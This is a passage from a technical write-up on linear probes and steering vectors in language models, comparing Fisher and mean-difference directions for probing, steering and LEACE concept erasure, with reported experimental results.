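where M is the covariance of the new data with both classes together. This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Since u'Mv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the measure is simply the correlation between their scores on the new data. Two probes at a wide angle can still score examples alike, if they differ mainly along directions in which the data barely varies.

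Ying and colleagues fitted candidates on one dataset and tested them on others, in eight combinations of model, layer and subject area. A linear fit between the similarity and the measured AUROC had an R² of at least 0.93 in every combination, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine similarity.

They also derived why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the candidate's separation on the new data and Δ the Fisher distance there. If the classes are balanced and the reference is the Fisher direction, the similarity equals

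(s/Δ) √( (1 + Δ²/4) / (1 + s²/4) ),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as Δ grows. For Gaussian scores, AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both curves flatten as s increases, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Near chance, AUROC rises by about 0.056 for every 0.1 of similarity.

The limit s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels. Ying and colleagues computed M from the same examples they used to fit the reference. Because of data piling, a Fisher reference with almost no ridge gives nearly the same score to all of these examples that share a label. Correlating the candidate with such a reference is therefore almost the same as correlating it with the labels, which makes the result less surprising. Their main results use a logistic reference, but the Fisher reference gave similar fits, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99.

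The similarity measure therefore doesn't save labels. A researcher who has labelled examples of the new data can compute the candidate's AUROC on them directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why two probes agree or disagree.

It also needs a Fisher reference. Using a mean difference instead lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. With a Fisher reference, Σ*v equals δ*, so the numerator depends on the candidate only through u'δ*, the difference between the candidate's average scores for the two classes. With v = δ*, the numerator also contains u'Σ*δ*, which has no fixed relation to the candidate's AUROC. The lower R² reflects a limitation of mean differences as references and is not evidence that mean-difference probes transfer badly.

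### The direction that reads and the pattern it detects

A probe's weights specify how to compute a score, not how the activation changes when the concept is present. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. They recommended looking at the corresponding pattern instead, which is the covariance of each dimension with the score.

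For a score w'x, the pattern is the total covariance times w. For the Fisher direction, with a fraction π of positive examples, this is

(Σ + π(1 − π)δδ') Σ⁻¹δ = (1 + π(1 − π)Δ²) δ.

The pattern of the Fisher direction is the mean difference. The within-class covariance alone gives the same pattern, since Σw = δ. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the weights (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), so the suppressor's entry in the pattern is zero.

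Steering adds a displacement to the activation, so the pattern (the mean difference) should work better than the weights (the Fisher direction). For example, if the within-class variance is 100 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the classes are 2.12 standard deviations apart along each, so that Δ = 3, then the mean difference is (21.2, 0.67) and the Fisher direction is (0.21, 6.7). Adding the mean difference moves an activation by 2.12 standard deviations along each direction, from one class to the other. Adding a vector of the same length along the Fisher direction moves it by 67 standard deviations along the second direction and hardly at all along the first, which probably produces an activation unlike any the model has processed.

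More generally, among all displacements v with the same √(v'Σ⁻¹v), which measures how unusual a displacement is relative to the noise, a displacement along the mean difference raises the Fisher score most. This result describes only the data, so experiments are needed to test whether later layers respond to the mean difference.

Displacements and probes also transfer differently from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M predicts model B's activations from model A's, and a second matrix N predicts A's from B's. A displacement v in A becomes Mv in B. To apply a probe w from A to an activation x from B, we must first map x to Nx. Since w'(Nx) = (N'w)'x, the corresponding probe in B is N'w.

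Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between three models on 12,800 neutral texts, with no concept labels. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the AUROC above chance that the target model's own probe achieved. The carried mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. When measured by separation instead of AUROC, the probes kept 65–79%, which narrows the gap between probing and steering. A researcher with few labels might be able to reuse a probe from a model that already has many.

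### Steering experiments

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement about a Spanish word. They added a direction to the model's activations at the end of the new statement and measured how much the model's preference between the two labels changed. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones.

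When the directions came from statements about cities and their negations, steering from false to true with the mean difference had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.81 and 0.61. For steering from true to false, logistic regression did slightly better in the larger model, with 1.00 against 0.95.

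Part of the difference may come from how they set the vectors' lengths. They scaled each vector so that adding it moved its own probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. A probe's vector is then as long as the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.3, the logistic vector would be less than a third as long as the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio used the same scaling.

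A direction can steer a model well even when probes trained on the same data perform poorly. In the smaller model, steering with the mean difference between activations on likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, although probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth in general. The steering test used only Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, so the vector may have changed the probability the model assigned to the statement.

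To avoid the problem of unequal lengths, Sadeghi and Becker steered with directions along the whole ridge path and compared their steering effects at the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

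Probes worked best near λ = τ in the main experiment, but steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. In a sweep over ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing in 59 of 60 combinations, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering for truthfulness along the mean difference had no positive effect. The combinations share models and texts, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

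It is less certain how much of the effect is lost by steering with the probe's direction. The table shows each direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference at the main layer. "Best" is the direction that steered best on one half of the held-out data, with its effect measured on the other half. With matched texts, Sadeghi and Becker used the same wording for probing and steering.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best, original texts | Best, matched texts |
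|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference with the original texts, but this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third with matched texts. The values for truthfulness in Gemma are high mostly because the mean difference steered weakly. Removing the instruction before the question reduced the mean difference's effect by two thirds.

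A simple model explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference, δ, changes the behaviour, and that the rest only adds side effects. Near the probe's end of the path, the directions had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, but at the same level of side effects, a push along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along δ. The model's predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00.

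These effects are changes in probabilities, not in what the model writes. For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker looked at written answers. They steered the models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions and counted how many wrong, inconsistent answers turned into abstentions. In Llama, the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points and the best probe's direction by 32. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and 18 for both in Gemma. So a probe's direction can sometimes steer about as well as the mean difference.

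*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests the Fisher direction for steering the language of a model's answers. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance to the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference scored 84.5 on average, trained probes 48.6 and the Fisher direction 23.6. The mean difference beat the Fisher direction in all 32 languages.

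The comparison is not quite fair, because the mean difference came from 10 million tokens per language and the Fisher direction from 100,000. The mean difference also contrasted the target language with the language of the question, while the Fisher direction contrasted it with all other languages. Still, these differences in setup seem unlikely to explain the 61-point gap.

Results are less consistent for safety-relevant behaviours. Bajwa and Poesio steered the activations on a transcript and then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. On new data about high stakes, steering at twice the usual strength had an effect of 1.34 with the mean difference and 0.32 with the logistic direction. The mean difference also did best for deception. For sycophancy, the best direction came from a logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight, and the mean difference had a strongly negative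 effect at the usual strength.

A second language model also rated the steered model's replies from 1 to 10. On new data, steering hardly changed these ratings in most cases, even where it changed the model's answers about a transcript. Changing a model's judgement of a text is therefore not good evidence that a vector will change its behaviour. For sycophancy, the usual push along the mean difference raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but coherence fell to 4.2.

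The best probe is usually not the best steering vector, but how well a direction separates the positive and negative examples helps to predict whether steering along it will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering along the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose examples were better separated along that direction.

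With few labels, the estimated mean difference may be a poor steering vector. In the running example with uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance and Δ = 3, the true mean difference has a squared length of 9, while the noise in its estimate has a squared length of about 82, so the estimate's cosine with the true direction is only about 0.31. Sadeghi and Becker estimated their directions from 1,000 reviews and 2,944 answers, so their results may not carry over to 200 labels.

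### Erasing a concept uses both vectors

Researchers sometimes remove a concept from the activations, for example to test whether the model uses it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all class means are equal. Removing the concept therefore requires removing the differences between the class means. Many linear maps do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average.

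Its general formula whitens the activations, removes the component that goes with the labels, and undoes the whitening. With two classes and an invertible covariance, it simplifies to

x − δ × w'(x − m) / (w'δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where m is the overall mean. The formula uses the Fisher direction to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. The original formula uses the total covariance, but this only rescales w, and the scale cancels.

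In the two-dimensional example, take m = 0 and an activation (x₁, x₂). The formula gives

(x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − 0.8x₂)(1, 0) = (0.8x₂, x₂).

LEACE leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with the value predicted from the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the class means, but with balanced classes the mean squared change to the activations would be 1.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

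Projecting out the Fisher direction instead would not erase the concept, because the class means would still differ. A new probe could separate the classes by 0.47 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.63. So if a probe stops working after an intervention, that doesn't show that the concept is gone.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using representations from BERT, an older language model. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer recover it, while the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

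The guarantee applies to the class means the eraser uses, and with few labels these can be far from the true means. In the running example with uncorrelated dimensions and Δ = 3, even an eraser with the exact covariance would leave the true class means about 2.85 standard deviations apart. A new probe trained on the same 200 examples would fail to detect the concept, but one trained on many more could still detect it almost as well as before.
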